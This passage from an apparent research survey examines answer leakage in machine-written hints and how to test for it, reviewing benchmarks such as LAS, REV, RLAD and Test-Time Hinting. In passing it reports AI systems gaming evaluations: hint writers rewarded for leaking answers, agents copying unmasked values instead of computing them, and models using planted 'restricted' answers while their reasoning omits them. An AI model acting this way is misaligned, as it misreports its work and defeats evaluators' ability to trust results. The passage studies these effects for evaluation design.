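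*Inferential Question Answering* (2026) shows how quickly deletions add up. Its benchmark, QUIT, tests whether models can infer answers from hints that don't state them. During the final checks, people accepted some answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, which could turn harmless hints into leaks. For example, if "Holland" became an acceptable answer alongside "the Netherlands", any hint containing "Holland" would leak the answer.

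The researchers therefore ran their leak filter again and deleted every question with at least one leaking hint. This cut the benchmark from 8,095 questions to 7,401, a loss of 8.6%. Each question had five hints, so if leaks were independent, a leak rate of 1.8% per hint would cause this loss.

### How many hints people change

*HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the clearest cases of people rewriting machine-written hints. GPT-5.2, with access to the solutions, wrote step-by-step hints for 176 olympiad-style problems, an average of eight per problem and about 1,400 in total. Human experts then checked the hints, including whether they revealed the answer, and rewrote them to be correct, clear and suitable for teaching. The dataset description doesn't give the number of hints the experts changed or the number that had leaked the answer. Canedo and Chethan don't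 report how many error messages they rewrote either.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed every message drafted by an AI mathematics tutor before a student saw it. They edited or rewrote 926 of 3,617 drafts (25.6%), mainly for pacing (44.3% of edits), clarity (33.6%) and tone (19.5%). The study did not record leakage as a separate category, so it doesn't show how many edits removed an answer.

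Some of the tutors' edits gave students more help. In one case, the student had chosen the right option, and the AI tutor drafted a question asking why it was correct. The human tutor replaced the question with an explanation. That may have been the right choice for an impatient student, but the explanation also did some of the reasoning for the student.

In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) studied 117 teachers who reviewed AI-written feedback on students' answers. The teachers left 1,050 of 1,349 drafts unchanged, and about half of them never edited a draft. When they did edit, they often replaced detailed explanations with short corrections, a category that includes giving the right answer. Giving the answer isn't necessarily a fault here, because the student has already responded, but the finding shows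 that human editing doesn't automatically reduce leakage.

For *Delulu* (2026), a dataset of deliberately faulty computer code, three experts reviewed 1,957 examples, edited 207 and rejected six. The researchers then reran all 207 edited examples and confirmed that each still produced the intended kind of error.

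## Testing whether the answer can be recovered from the guidance

A recovery test withholds something the solver should need, usually the problem itself, and checks whether the solver can still produce the answer. If a solver that has seen the hint but not the bead problem answers 9/32, the hint probably gave away the answer. The test can catch an answer in unexpected wording because nobody has to decide in advance which words count as a leak.

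A solver may guess the correct answer even when the guidance doesn't leak it. On a yes-or-no question, a solver that sees neither the problem nor the guidance will be right about half the time. The test should therefore compare the solver's accuracy with and without the guidance, with the problem hidden in both cases.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

An early version of the test comes from research on models that explain their own answers. A good explanation should improve *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. But an explanation can also improve it by stating the output. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two effects.

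Their observer is another language model, T5-Base, which they train to predict the first model's outputs. During training, they hide either the question or the explanation at random so that the observer learns to predict from either one alone. For each item, the observer then predicts the output from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone.

The prediction from the explanation alone gives the *leak indicator*, kᵢ. It is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other two predictions give the explanation's effect on item i:

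dᵢ = (1 if right with question and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with the question alone, otherwise 0)

The *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) score averages this effect separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then takes the midpoint:

LAS₀ = mean of dᵢ over items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ = mean of dᵢ over items with kᵢ = 1

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

One of their items asks when people buy more products. The answer to predict was "economic boom", but the human-written explanation was "being able to use", which was the text of another option. The observer couldn't get the answer from the explanation, so k = 0. It was right with the question alone and wrong when the explanation was added, so d = −1.

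Suppose explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 45 points on leaking items and by 3 points on the rest. The adjusted score is (45 + 3) / 2 = 24, regardless of what proportion of the items leak.

| Share of items that leak | Plain average gain | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 | 24 |
| 50% | 24.0 | 24 |
| 97% | 43.7 | 24 |

Hase and colleagues weight leaking and non-leaking explanations equally because a plain average would reflect almost only the leaking ones. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in a set of sentence pairs. They don't regard a leak as a fault in an explanation, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer.

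For hints, which have a different purpose, a score of 24 is ambiguous. It could mean that the hints add 24 points on both leaking and non-leaking items, or that they add 45 points on leaking items, mostly by disclosing the answer, and 3 points on non-leaking ones. Anyone who uses the score to judge guidance should therefore also report LAS₀ and the number of items it is based on. If 97% of 1,000 items leak, LAS₀ is based on 30 items, and each of those counts about 32 times as much towards the final score as a leaking item.

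Lucky guesses also cause some explanations that don't leak the answer to be counted as leaks. In the sentence-pair task, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An observer that guessed at random among these three labels would mark a third of uninformative explanations as leaks.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, object more broadly to scores that rely on a separate observer, because the same explanation of the same model could get a different score with a different observer. They also point out that the form of an explanation can reveal the label. Explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to go with implication, and "A is not a B" with contradiction. An observer could learn this pattern and predict the label without using what A and B are.

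### Measuring what a rationale adds to the answer

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with leaks by putting the answer on both sides of the comparison. For each question and answer, they build a *vacuous rationale* that merely joins the two into a sentence. For the question of where mushrooms can be kept fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then measure how much the real rationale adds to it:

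REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here y is the answer, r is the real rationale and b is the vacuous one. The two evaluating models, g and g′, each give the probability of y based on their input. If that probability is 50% with the vacuous rationale and 80% when the real one is added, REV is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. A score of zero means the real rationale adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the answer less probable.

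On a set of commonsense questions, LAS and a similar measure that does not adjust for leaks both gave high scores to the vacuous rationales. REV is designed to give them low scores. It also penalised knowledge-base sentences that contained the right answer but had little to do with the question.

REV is good at exposing a rationale that contains only the answer, but it is less useful for finding leaks in guidance that also contains something worthwhile. A hint that explains a method and then states the answer should score about as well as one that only explains the method, because the answer is already in b. The highest possible score may also be small. If g′ already gives the answer a probability of 95%, even a perfect rationale can score only about 0.07 bits.

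A later information-based measure, RORA (2024), uses a small model to find features of a rationale that give away the answer. It then makes the evaluating model insensitive to those features, so that only the remaining content can raise the score. A disguised leak that the small model can't exploit may still raise it.

### RLAD and the solver that sees only the abstraction

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether answers can be recovered from guidance for mathematics problems. The guidance consists of *abstractions*, short descriptions of useful methods and facts. One problem is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025, and to give the answer as m + n, where m/n is the probability in lowest terms.

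The abstraction for this problem is advice to write each divisor as a list of exponents. A subset then has the required least common multiple if, for every prime, some member has the largest exponent allowed. The example in the abstraction uses different numbers, so the solver still has to apply the idea to 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², count the subsets that qualify (27,904 out of 32,768), reduce the fraction to 109/128, and add the numerator and denominator to get 237.

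Qu and colleagues produced the first abstractions by having Qwen3 models attempt each problem and a stronger model, o4-mini, summarise what was useful in the attempts. A summary of solutions can easily include their answers. To check for this, they gave the base model each abstraction without the problem, sampled 16 answers, and required all 16 to be wrong.

They then trained a writer and a solver together:

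1. The writer starts by imitating abstractions from o4-mini. Qu and colleagues discard any that leak the answer, and any that don't raise the success rate of another model, GPT-4.1-mini.
2. The writer produces new abstractions from the problem alone.
3. The solver attempts the problem with an abstraction in view, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The writer earns the solver's average success rate. If the solver is right in 6 of 16 attempts, the writer's reward is 0.375.

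The solver also trains on problems without an abstraction, but receives no reward for solving them. This is meant to stop it from learning to ignore the abstractions.

Rewarding the writer for the solver's success encourages it to disclose the answer, as in other systems that reward guidance this way. Qu and colleagues recognise that a writer could earn a high reward by solving the problem itself. They instruct the writer not to reveal the solution and use a reviewer model to check whether the abstraction contains the answer. They don't report how many abstractions the reviewer rejected, or how many failed the 16-sample test.

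On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the trained solver averaged 42.5% with abstractions and 38.0% without. The abstractions also raised the accuracy of o4-mini, a much stronger solver, from 80.4% to 85.8%. The trained writer is given only the problem, so it can leak only an answer it worked out itself. A weaker model's answers would often be wrong on the problems that o4-mini can't solve, so leaks seem unlikely to explain much of o4-mini's gain.

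### Clues that need the problem

Hiding the whole problem makes the test miss any leak that the solver needs the problem to decode. Suppose the abstraction for the divisor problem ended with "the chance that the condition fails is 19/128". A solver that could see the problem would only have to subtract this from 1 to get 109/128, and then add 109 and 128. Without the problem, it would have no reason to do either, so all 16 answers would probably be wrong and the abstraction would pass the test.

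The 23/32 hint for the bead problem would pass for the same reason. Text searches also miss such leaks, so using both checks may not help.

It would help to hide only the information needed to solve the problem and keep the instructions for turning a leaked value into the final answer. For example, a solver that saw only "The probability is m/n in lowest terms. Find m + n" could turn a leaked 19/128 into 147 without knowing anything about divisors. This test takes more work to prepare, because someone has to divide each problem into those two parts.

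### Rare successes

A solver can fail all 16 attempts even if the abstraction sometimes lets it recover the answer. If it recovers the answer 10% of the time, the chance of no success in 16 attempts is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%.

| True recovery rate | Chance of passing with 16 attempts | Chance of passing with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 3% | under 0.001% |

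A 10% recovery rate can matter a great deal in training. If a leak raises a solver's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from about 8% to 57%, and the model starts to learn from successes caused by the leak.

An experiment designed for another purpose shows how often small samples miss successes. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, cut them off at various points and let the model continue from there. At 76 of the 160 points, none of the first eight continuations reached the right answer. After 64 continuations, 28 of those 76 points had produced at least one correct answer.

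Requiring zero successes can also be too strict. If the answer to a problem is 2, a model that knows nothing about it may still guess 2. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a lucky guess, an abstraction that leaks nothing would fail the 16-sample test 56% of the time. A fairer rule would reject an abstraction only if the solver does clearly better with it than with no information.

### How Test-Time Hinting makes its hints

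An experimenter can easily withhold part of a question about an image by removing the picture and leaving the words. Hou and colleagues do this in Test-Time Hinting, in which a small model writes hints for larger models that answer multiple-choice questions.

They start by finding the larger models' errors. Each of three solvers (Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano) answers 17,056 training questions three times. Hou and colleagues keep the questions that a solver got right every time or wrong every time. They then use three roles to produce a hint for each:

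- The *proposer*, GPT-5, sees the image, the question, the correct answer with a rationale, and the solver's answer and reasoning. It writes a hint aimed at the solver's error, or one that supports an answer that was already right.
- The *editor*, also GPT-5, revises hints that leak the answer, sound too certain or include unnecessary reasoning. It also makes sure that each hint contrasts two plausible alternatives.
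- The *verifier* is the solver itself. It answers the question again with the hint, and if it is wrong the proposer tries again, for up to three rounds.

The verifier tests only whether the solver gets the right answer, so it would approve a hint that stated the answer outright. The editor has to catch such hints. It revised 8.4% of first-round proposals, and Hou and colleagues dropped the 2.6% of hints that still broke the editor's rules at the end.

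The small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, then learns to write hints like the successful ones, given the image, the question and the name of the solver. In a further round of training, its reward is 1 if the hint corrects a wrong answer, 0 if a right answer stays right, −0.5 if a wrong answer stays wrong, and −1 if the hint spoils a right answer. This reward doesn't penalize leaks, but the small model never sees the correct answer, so the only answer it can disclose is its own guess.

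The finished hints raised the three solvers' accuracy by 3.8 to 7.7 points on 1,145 test questions from the same benchmark, A-OKVQA. Hints written for a different image did not raise accuracy.

### Probes that see only text

Hou and colleagues checked 100 hints by hand and found no leaks. But an untrained version of the same hint writer leaned towards one option in 72 of its 1,145 hints (6.3%), even though it was told not to reveal an answer.

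The three sample hints that Hou and colleagues print are less reassuring, because each opens by contrasting the right option with the solver's original mistake. For example, one question asks who three people in a fire truck are. The solver had chosen "firefighters", the right answer is "visitors", and the hint begins "Firefighters vs visitors". A solver that took the contrast as a sign that its first choice was wrong could switch to the other option without looking at the image again. But Hou and colleagues chose these examples because the hints worked, so the examples may not be typical.

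Hou and colleagues looked for such clues across all the hints by training small, simple models, called *probes*, to predict the right option from text alone. Some probes receive only the four answer options, and others receive the options and the hint. None receive the image or the question. If the hints consistently favoured the right option, the probes that receive them should predict it more accurately.

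Hou and colleagues built three versions. Two use a fixed language model to turn the text into numbers, then pass them to either a linear classifier or a small neural network. The third and most flexible version also trains the language model.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Options only | Hints for Claude 4.5 Haiku | Hints for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Hints for GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24.6 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
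| Small network | 25.7 | 23.6 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Fully trained | 27.4 | 28.6 | 23.9 | 30.5 |

Random guessing would score 25%, and none of the probes did significantly better with a hint than without. Hints that narrowed the choice to two options would have raised accuracy to about 50%, so such hints were probably uncommon, provided the probes can match a hint to the options.

That condition may not hold. The two simpler probes work from a summary of 384 numbers, which may not preserve which option the hint mentions. The fully trained probe is more capable, but its results are imprecise. For two of the three solvers, the 95% confidence interval with hints runs from about 22% or 23% to over 37%. Running the same probes on hints written to name the right option would show how large a leak they can detect.

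### Solvers that can't see the image

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the solvers themselves could recover the answer from the hint. Each solver received the question and options without the image, once with the hint and once without. The solvers are far more capable than the probes and can decode clues that depend on the question.

Across four benchmarks, solvers given the hint but no image scored 24 to 44 points below solvers given both. They also scored 22 to 38 points below what the small model that wrote the hints scored when it answered the questions directly. If the hints regularly disclosed that model's answers, a capable solver should have come much closer to its accuracy.

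The large gap between results with and without the image mostly reflects how much these questions depend on the image. It doesn't show how much of the guided gain comes from clues in the text. A more direct test is to compare the hint's gain without the image to its gain with the image.

| Accuracy on A-OKVQA (%) | No image, no hint | No image, with hint | Rise | Image, no hint | Image and hint | Rise |
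|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50.83 | 53.19 | 2.36 | 78.25 | 84.28 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49.00 | 53.54 | 4.54 | 82.88 | 90.57 | 7.69 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 50.66 | 54.41 | 3.75 | 84.37 | 88.12 | 3.75 |

The hint raised GPT-5 Nano's accuracy by exactly as much without the image as with it. Across all four benchmarks, the hint raised accuracy without the image in ten of twelve cases, by as much as 6.3 points, and lowered it slightly in the other two. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the hints can carry "a mild cue", but conclude that it doesn't account for most of the gains.

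One rise in each row can't simply be subtracted from the other. A solver without the image gets about half of the questions wrong, and the hint may help it on questions it would have answered correctly with the image alone. In that case, the clue in the hint would add little to the guided gain. Comparing the two conditions question by question would show how much the two rises overlap.

A hint can improve a solver's results without the image by supplying either the answer or evidence for it, and this test does not distinguish between them. For example, a hint that mentions "casual summer clothes and sunglasses" describes some of what the writer saw. A solver could use that description to reason its way to "visitors", much as it would have used the picture.

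### Whether the writer's mistakes reach the solver

If a writer works from its own guess at the answer, another way to look for leaks is to examine the questions it gets wrong. A hint that reveals a wrong guess should push the solver towards the same wrong option. Hou and colleagues therefore asked the writer to answer each question, selected the ones it got wrong, and counted how often the solvers chose the writer's wrong option.

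On A-OKVQA, Claude 4.5 Haiku chose the hint writer's wrong answer 28% of the time without the hint and 26% with it. The rates were 24% and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and 23% in both cases for GPT-5 Nano. The hint did not make the writer's mistake more common in any of the twelve combinations of solver and benchmark. In eleven of them, the solver was right more often with the hint, even though the writer didn't have the correct answer.

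This is stronger evidence against disclosure than the manual inspection, because it covers every test question that the writer got wrong and doesn't depend on anyone spotting a leak. It is weaker evidence about the questions that the writer got right. Training penalised hints that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which could have taught the writer to favour an option only when it was confident. Such leaks would mostly disclose correct answers, and this check would miss them.

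Hou and colleagues also trained another copy of Qwen3-VL-4B to answer the questions, and told the solvers its choice and confidence. This model was right 85.8% of the time, but Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.0% when it received those answers. The other two solvers improved, but less than they did with hints. Disclosing a fallible model's answers therefore can't easily reproduce the gains from the hints.

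The check doesn't work directly for a writer that sees the reference answer, since that writer has no wrong guesses to pass on. An experimenter could supply wrong answers by giving the writer a false reference for a sample of problems. If solvers then chose the false answer more often, the guidance must be steering them towards whatever answer the writer sees. The false answers would have to be plausible, because a capable writer might notice that the reference was wrong.

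### Withholding the ability to reason

An experimenter can also leave the problem in view but limit the solver's reasoning, either by using a weak solver or by disabling a model's thinking (the long working-out that many models produce before they answer). Copying a stated answer takes almost no reasoning, so a direct leak should help such a solver a lot, and much more than a useful fact or method would.

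This kind of test suits systems in which one model asks another for help. Lee, Kang and colleagues trained a small model, FlyBy-4B, to send short questions to stronger models when it gets stuck. On 1,158 hard problems, its pass@8 was 46.0%, against 21.2% for its base model. That gain would be much less interesting if the stronger models were supplying the answers.

Several safeguards make answer leakage harder. The stronger models never see the original problem, and the system rejects questions that copy too much of it. Their instructions allow them to give concepts, theorems, formulas and facts, but not a final answer, a numerical result or an option letter. During training, Lee, Kang and colleagues also deleted the correct answer wherever it appeared in a reply.

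A paraphrased question could still leak the answer despite these safeguards. For the bead problem, the small model might send the same question about coloured cards and receive the probabilities of the three orders. A model with its thinking disabled could probably still add those probabilities, so a jump in its score would reveal the leak.

A small rise in the weak solver's score is harder to interpret, because the solver may be unable to use any help. Lee, Kang and colleagues found that larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones from the same kind of relevant information. The experimenter should therefore also show the weak solver some replies that do contain the answer. If its score rises sharply with those replies but barely changes with the real ones, direct leaks are probably rare. An answer that takes several steps to decode could still go undetected, because the weak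 solver may fail to decode it.

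## How leakage inflates measured gains on reasoning benchmarks

A solver may score higher with guidance because it used the method in the guidance, because it took the answer from it, or because almost any change to the prompt would have raised its score. Measuring four scores separates these effects. The figures here are invented.

| Condition | Score | Rise from the row above | What the rise measures |
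|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40% | | |
| Mismatched guidance | 43% | 3 points | The changed prompt |
| Matching guidance, leaks removed | 55% | 12 points | Useful method |
| Matching guidance as written | 65% | 10 points | Leaked answers |

Guidance raises the score by 25 points, 10 of which come from leaked answers. *Mismatched guidance* is written for a different problem, so it changes the prompt in a similar way without offering relevant help. Some researchers use generic advice instead, such as "look for symmetry".

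The split between leakage and method is only approximate, because removing a leak often removes some of the method too, and mismatched guidance can mislead the solver. Hou and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 78.3% with no hint, 84.3% with matching hints, 76.2% with a fixed instruction to rely on visual evidence, and 74.9% with hints written for a different image. The benefit of a matching hint is therefore 6.0, 8.0 or 9.4 points, depending on whether it is compared with no hint, the fixed instruction or a mismatched hint.

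### Self-reflections with the answers redacted

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, an early comparison of this kind, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten existing tests. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct one and wrote a reflection that included an explanation of its error, a step-by-step solution and general advice. A program then blanked out the letters and text of all the answer options in the reflection, and the model retried the question with some or all of it.

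| What GPT-4 saw before its second attempt | Accuracy after it (%) |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 78.6 |
| Only that its first answer was wrong | 82.7 |
| General advice, redacted | 84.0 |
| Explanation of the error, redacted | 87.6 |
| Step-by-step solution, redacted | 92.5 |
| Whole reflection, redacted | 93.2 |
| Whole reflection, unredacted | 97.1 |

These models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows how hard it is to remove a leak. Renze and Guven took the gap between the last two rows as evidence that redaction had eliminated direct leaks, but answer-equivalent leaks could remain. In the sample reflection shown to the models, the answer is 16 and the solution ends with "The product of 4*4 is 16." With the 16 redacted, the solver only has to multiply 4 by 4. Renze and Guven acknowledge that the redacted explanations, instructions and solutions still leak information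 indirectly. The redacted reflection added 10.5 points to what GPT-4 gained from being told its answer was wrong, and that increase reflects both useful method and leaked answers.

The balance varied a lot between models.

| Points added | Knowing the first answer was wrong | Redacted reflection | Unredacted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.7 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
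| Llama 2 70B | 10.5 | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2 | 0.2 | 15.7 |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, almost all the benefit of the reflection came from the text the program had blanked out. One model's result is therefore weak evidence of how much leakage contributes to another's.

Even telling a model only that its first answer was wrong helps it guess, because this rules out an option. GPT-4 missed 214 questions and corrected 41 of them after receiving only this message, which raised its score by 4.1 points. If every question had five options, guessing among the other four would have corrected about 53. The rise is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 reasoned better the second time.

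The scoring also favoured the reflections, because the models retried only the questions they had missed and a second attempt could never lower a score. The mismatched hints that Hou and colleagues tested corrected 20.9% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's wrong answers but made 10.2% of its right ones wrong. Retrying only the missed questions would have left out the newly wrong answers and turned a loss of 3.4 points into an apparent gain of 4.5.

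### Planting the correct answer

Giving the solver the answer but no method is the simplest way to see how much a leak can add. *Unspoken Hints* describes such an experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 100 problems from each of four datasets. Some prompts attributed the answer to a respected professor, while others presented it as restricted data that a research assistant had supposedly forgotten to delete.

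| Reported accuracy (%) | No answer given | From a professor | "Restricted data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | 17.5 | 47.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | 67.7 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, AIME | 68.5 | 94.4 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Hard | 68.0 | 89.4 | 87.1 |

A leaked answer raised GPT-4o's score on AIME by more than 50 points. On GSM-Hard, its score rose by less than 10 points, even though every prompt contained the answer. Models don't always adopt an answer they are given, so a small gain from guidance doesn't show that the guidance didn't leak the answer.

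Some of the reported gains are also too large, apparently because the percentages cover only the outputs that followed the required format. Gemini's reported accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 68.0% to 87.1%, which matches 66 correct answers out of 97 valid outputs and then 81 out of 93. Over all 100 problems, the gain is 15 points rather than 19. On AIME, Gemini seems to have had 50 correct answers out of 73 valid outputs without the "restricted data" prompts and 49 out of 53 with them, so its reported accuracy rose by 24 points although it solved one problem fewer. GPT-4o's large gain on AIME doesn't come from this, because nearly all its outputs were valid.

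Leaks have a similar effect on agents that do research tasks. *ReplicationBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of astrophysics papers, and it masks the key values in each paper's text. When the values were left unmasked, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher by copying them instead of doing the calculations.

### What solvers say about a planted answer

A natural check is to see whether the solver's reasoning refers to the answer in the prompt. In the planted-answer experiment, GPT-4o mini reviewed every output for such references. When the prompt stated the correct answer to a mathematics problem as a plain number, the solvers referred to it in only 0–11% of outputs, depending on the model, dataset and wording.

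The clearest case is GPT-4o on AIME with the "restricted data" prompts. The number of correct answers rose from 17 to 68, but only three outputs mentioned the planted answer, so at least 48 of the 51 extra correct answers had reasoning that didn't mention it. Those prompts discouraged mentioning the answer by presenting it as something the model shouldn't have seen. But GPT-4o also mentioned the professor's answers to AIME problems in only 4% of outputs.

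Models mentioned the leaked answer more often when it was disguised as an arithmetic expression, perhaps because a solver has to work out an expression before using it. Gemini mentioned correct expressions in 76–92% of outputs and GPT-4o in 7–39%.

Mentioning the professor's answer doesn't prove that the solver relied on it. On GSM-Hard, Gemini mentioned the answer in 11% of outputs when the answer was correct and 63% when it was incorrect, and some of those mentions may have been disagreements. The solver's accuracy is better evidence of reliance than its reasoning. Gemini scored 89.4% when given correct answers and 44.9% when given incorrect ones, so the planted answers clearly influenced it.

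### A concept generator tested with several controls

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* includes most of the comparisons needed to separate the sources of a gain from guidance. A small writer model, Qwen2.5-7B, is given a problem without its answer and lists up to ten *concepts*, or ideas for solving it. The solver, Qwen2.5-32B, then makes 128 attempts at the problem, each using one concept, with the attempts spread evenly across the list.

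The researchers trained only the writer. For each training problem, it wrote eight lists of concepts, and the solver made 128 attempts with each list. In the more successful of two versions, a list's reward was the solver's accuracy with the best concept on it. The training set had 10,776 problems that the solver had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The test set had 1,000 other problems on which all 128 of its attempts had failed.

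| Guidance for the solver | pass@1 (%) | pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 19.0 |
| Ten generic hints | 0.32 | 22.6 |
| Trained writer's concepts for a different problem | – | 23.9 |
| Concepts from the untrained 7B writer | 0.77 | 28.9 |
| Concepts from an untrained 32B writer | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Trained writer's concepts for the right problem | 2.18 | 39.2 |

The unaided score is 19.0%, not zero, because a solver with a 1% chance of success per attempt still fails 128 times in a row about 28% of the time. When the researchers drew 1,280 new attempts per problem, the unaided score was almost the same, at 19.5%. If they had assumed it was still zero, they would have reported a gain of 39.2 points instead of 20.2.

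Mismatched concepts raised the score by 4.9 points, so the changed prompt may explain about a quarter of the gain. The other 15.3 points depend on the concepts matching the problem, so they come from useful methods, leaked answers or both.

#### How much the flagged leaks can explain

The researchers used a reviewer model to check the concepts for leaks. It flagged 0.44% of them, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged concept. This puts a limit on how much the flagged leaks could have added. If f is the share of problems with a flagged concept, then

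total gain = f × (gain on flagged problems) + (1 − f) × (gain on the rest)

The gain on the flagged problems can be at most 100 points, if the solver never solves them without guidance and always solves them with it. Since they make up 3% of the problems (f = 0.03), they contribute at most 3 of the 20.2 points, and the other 97% must account for at least 17.2.

The researchers conclude that "this proves that the gains cannot be explained by answer leakage". The arithmetic is sound for the leaks the reviewer found, but the conclusion also depends on how many the reviewer missed.

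#### Leaks that the reviewer could have missed

The reviewer's instructions allow partial solutions, and training seems to have made these more common. One test problem starts with x², integrates it repeatedly and asks for the sum of all the resulting functions. The untrained writer suggested using the series for the exponential function. The trained writer did some of the solver's work by calculating the first two integrals, x³/3 and x⁴/12, and proposing a general form for the rest.

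With ten concepts per problem, even a low leak rate can affect many problems. If each concept leaked independently at the rates Tian and colleagues found for their two writers' strategies (1.4% and 4.2%), 13% or 35% of problems would have at least one leak. In the worst case, those leaks could explain most or all of the 15.3-point gain. But this writer would probably leak less, because it hadn't seen the reference solutions and theirs had.

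The reviewer and the solver are also the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. The solver sees the problem and can reason at length, but the reviewer must answer yes or no immediately, without seeing the problem. The model could therefore miss a leak as the reviewer and still use it as the solver. If the reviewer missed the leaks in half of the affected problems, the limit would double to 6 points. For leaks to explain all 15.3 points, it would have to miss the leaks in about four-fifths of them.

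The same model also grades the answers. If it accepted one wrong answer in 1,000, then with 128 attempts per problem it would mark as solved about 12% of the problems the solver had never solved. Such errors would also raise the unaided score, so they would distort the gain only if they were more common with some kinds of guidance than with others.

#### Whether the writer could have known the answers

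This writer could leak only answers it had worked out itself. When the researchers trained another copy of the 7B model to answer such problems directly, it solved 16.3% of the test problems in one attempt and 24.7% within 128 attempts. A model of this size can therefore, in principle, learn to find enough answers to account for the 15.3 points.

The training reward would have encouraged the writer to state the answer in a concept, since one such concept could earn the whole list nearly full reward. The solver's low pass@1 doesn't rule this out. If the writer had put the correct answer in one concept out of ten on 16.3% of the problems, pass@1 would have risen by about 1.6 points, compared with the actual rise of 1.95.

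The best reason to doubt this explanation is that the training didn't penalise leaks, so a writer that had learned to pass on answers would have had no incentive to disguise them, and the reviewer should have caught most answers stated outright. Almost half of the total gain also came from the untrained writer's concepts, before the reward could have taught the writer to leak. The solver's reasoning became more varied with the trained writer's concepts, whereas stated answers would probably have made its attempts more alike.

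Leaked answers therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the gain, but the audit doesn't rule out that they contributed more than 3 points. Rechecking the concepts with the problem in view, or running a recovery test on them, would give a firmer limit.

### A gain that came from a weak baseline

Guidance can also appear to help because the unaided solver was at a disadvantage. To get more varied attempts, Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedSampling*, had a model name theorems that might help with a problem, then attempt the problem with each theorem in turn. On one problem about the maximum of an expression, 892 of 1,000 ordinary attempts used the same inequality, which led to the wrong answer, compared with only 77 attempts under the new method. Across the models they tested, they reported an average improvement of 21.8% in pass@50 on the MATH benchmark.

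*Beyond Repeated Sampling* traces most of this advantage to the settings used for the ordinary attempts. A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from the most likely candidates, and a setting called *top-p* determines how many candidates it considers. The original comparison used a top-p of 0.5, so the model considered only the most likely candidates that together made up half of the total probability, which made its attempts more alike.

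The researchers raised top-p to 0.95 and the *temperature* from 0.8 to 1.0. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more probable. They tested 25 combinations of writer and solver on 500 MATH problems, using the new settings both with and without guidance. Guidance lowered pass@50 in 24 of the combinations, by up to 2.2 points, and raised it by 0.1 points in the other. The new settings had already supplied the variety that the theorems were meant to add.

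This test left little room for improvement, because the unaided solvers' pass@50 was already between 89% and 96%. On harder problems that the solver had failed 100 times, the same method raised pass@50 by at most 6.8 points, even with the better settings, and lowered it for several pairs of models. For the original result, Handa and colleagues also reported the score from whichever number of theorems did best on each test, which tends to favour guidance even if it has no real effect.

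A leak audit wouldn't have found either problem, since naming a theorem rarely reveals an answer. Testing with mismatched guidance might have revealed the first problem, because irrelevant theorems would also have made the attempts more varied.

### Excluding items that leak

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) excluded leaking items from a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and recorded how this changed their sample. They were testing whether models locate these bugs more accurately than similar bugs outside the benchmark, which could be a sign of memorisation. Each model read a bug report and named up to three files it predicted the fix had changed. A report can leak the answer by naming one of the files actually changed, even though it isn't guidance in the usual sense.

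Yang and colleagues matched 199 benchmark reports with 199 control reports from the same software projects. A program searched each report for the name or full path of a file that the fix had changed. Such a name or path appeared in 63 benchmark reports (31.7%) and 57 control reports (28.6%). These are minimum figures, because the program looked only for exact matches. Since the two rates are similar, the leaks could have raised scores on both sets without creating much of a gap between them.

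To keep the comparison fair, the researchers dropped both reports in a pair if either leaked. This removed 98 pairs, including 76 in which only one report had leaked. They dropped one more pair because both reports described the same bug, leaving 100 pairs. The reports that passed the leak check differed in several ways from those that failed it.

| | 101 pairs without leaks | 98 pairs with leaks |
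|---|---|---|
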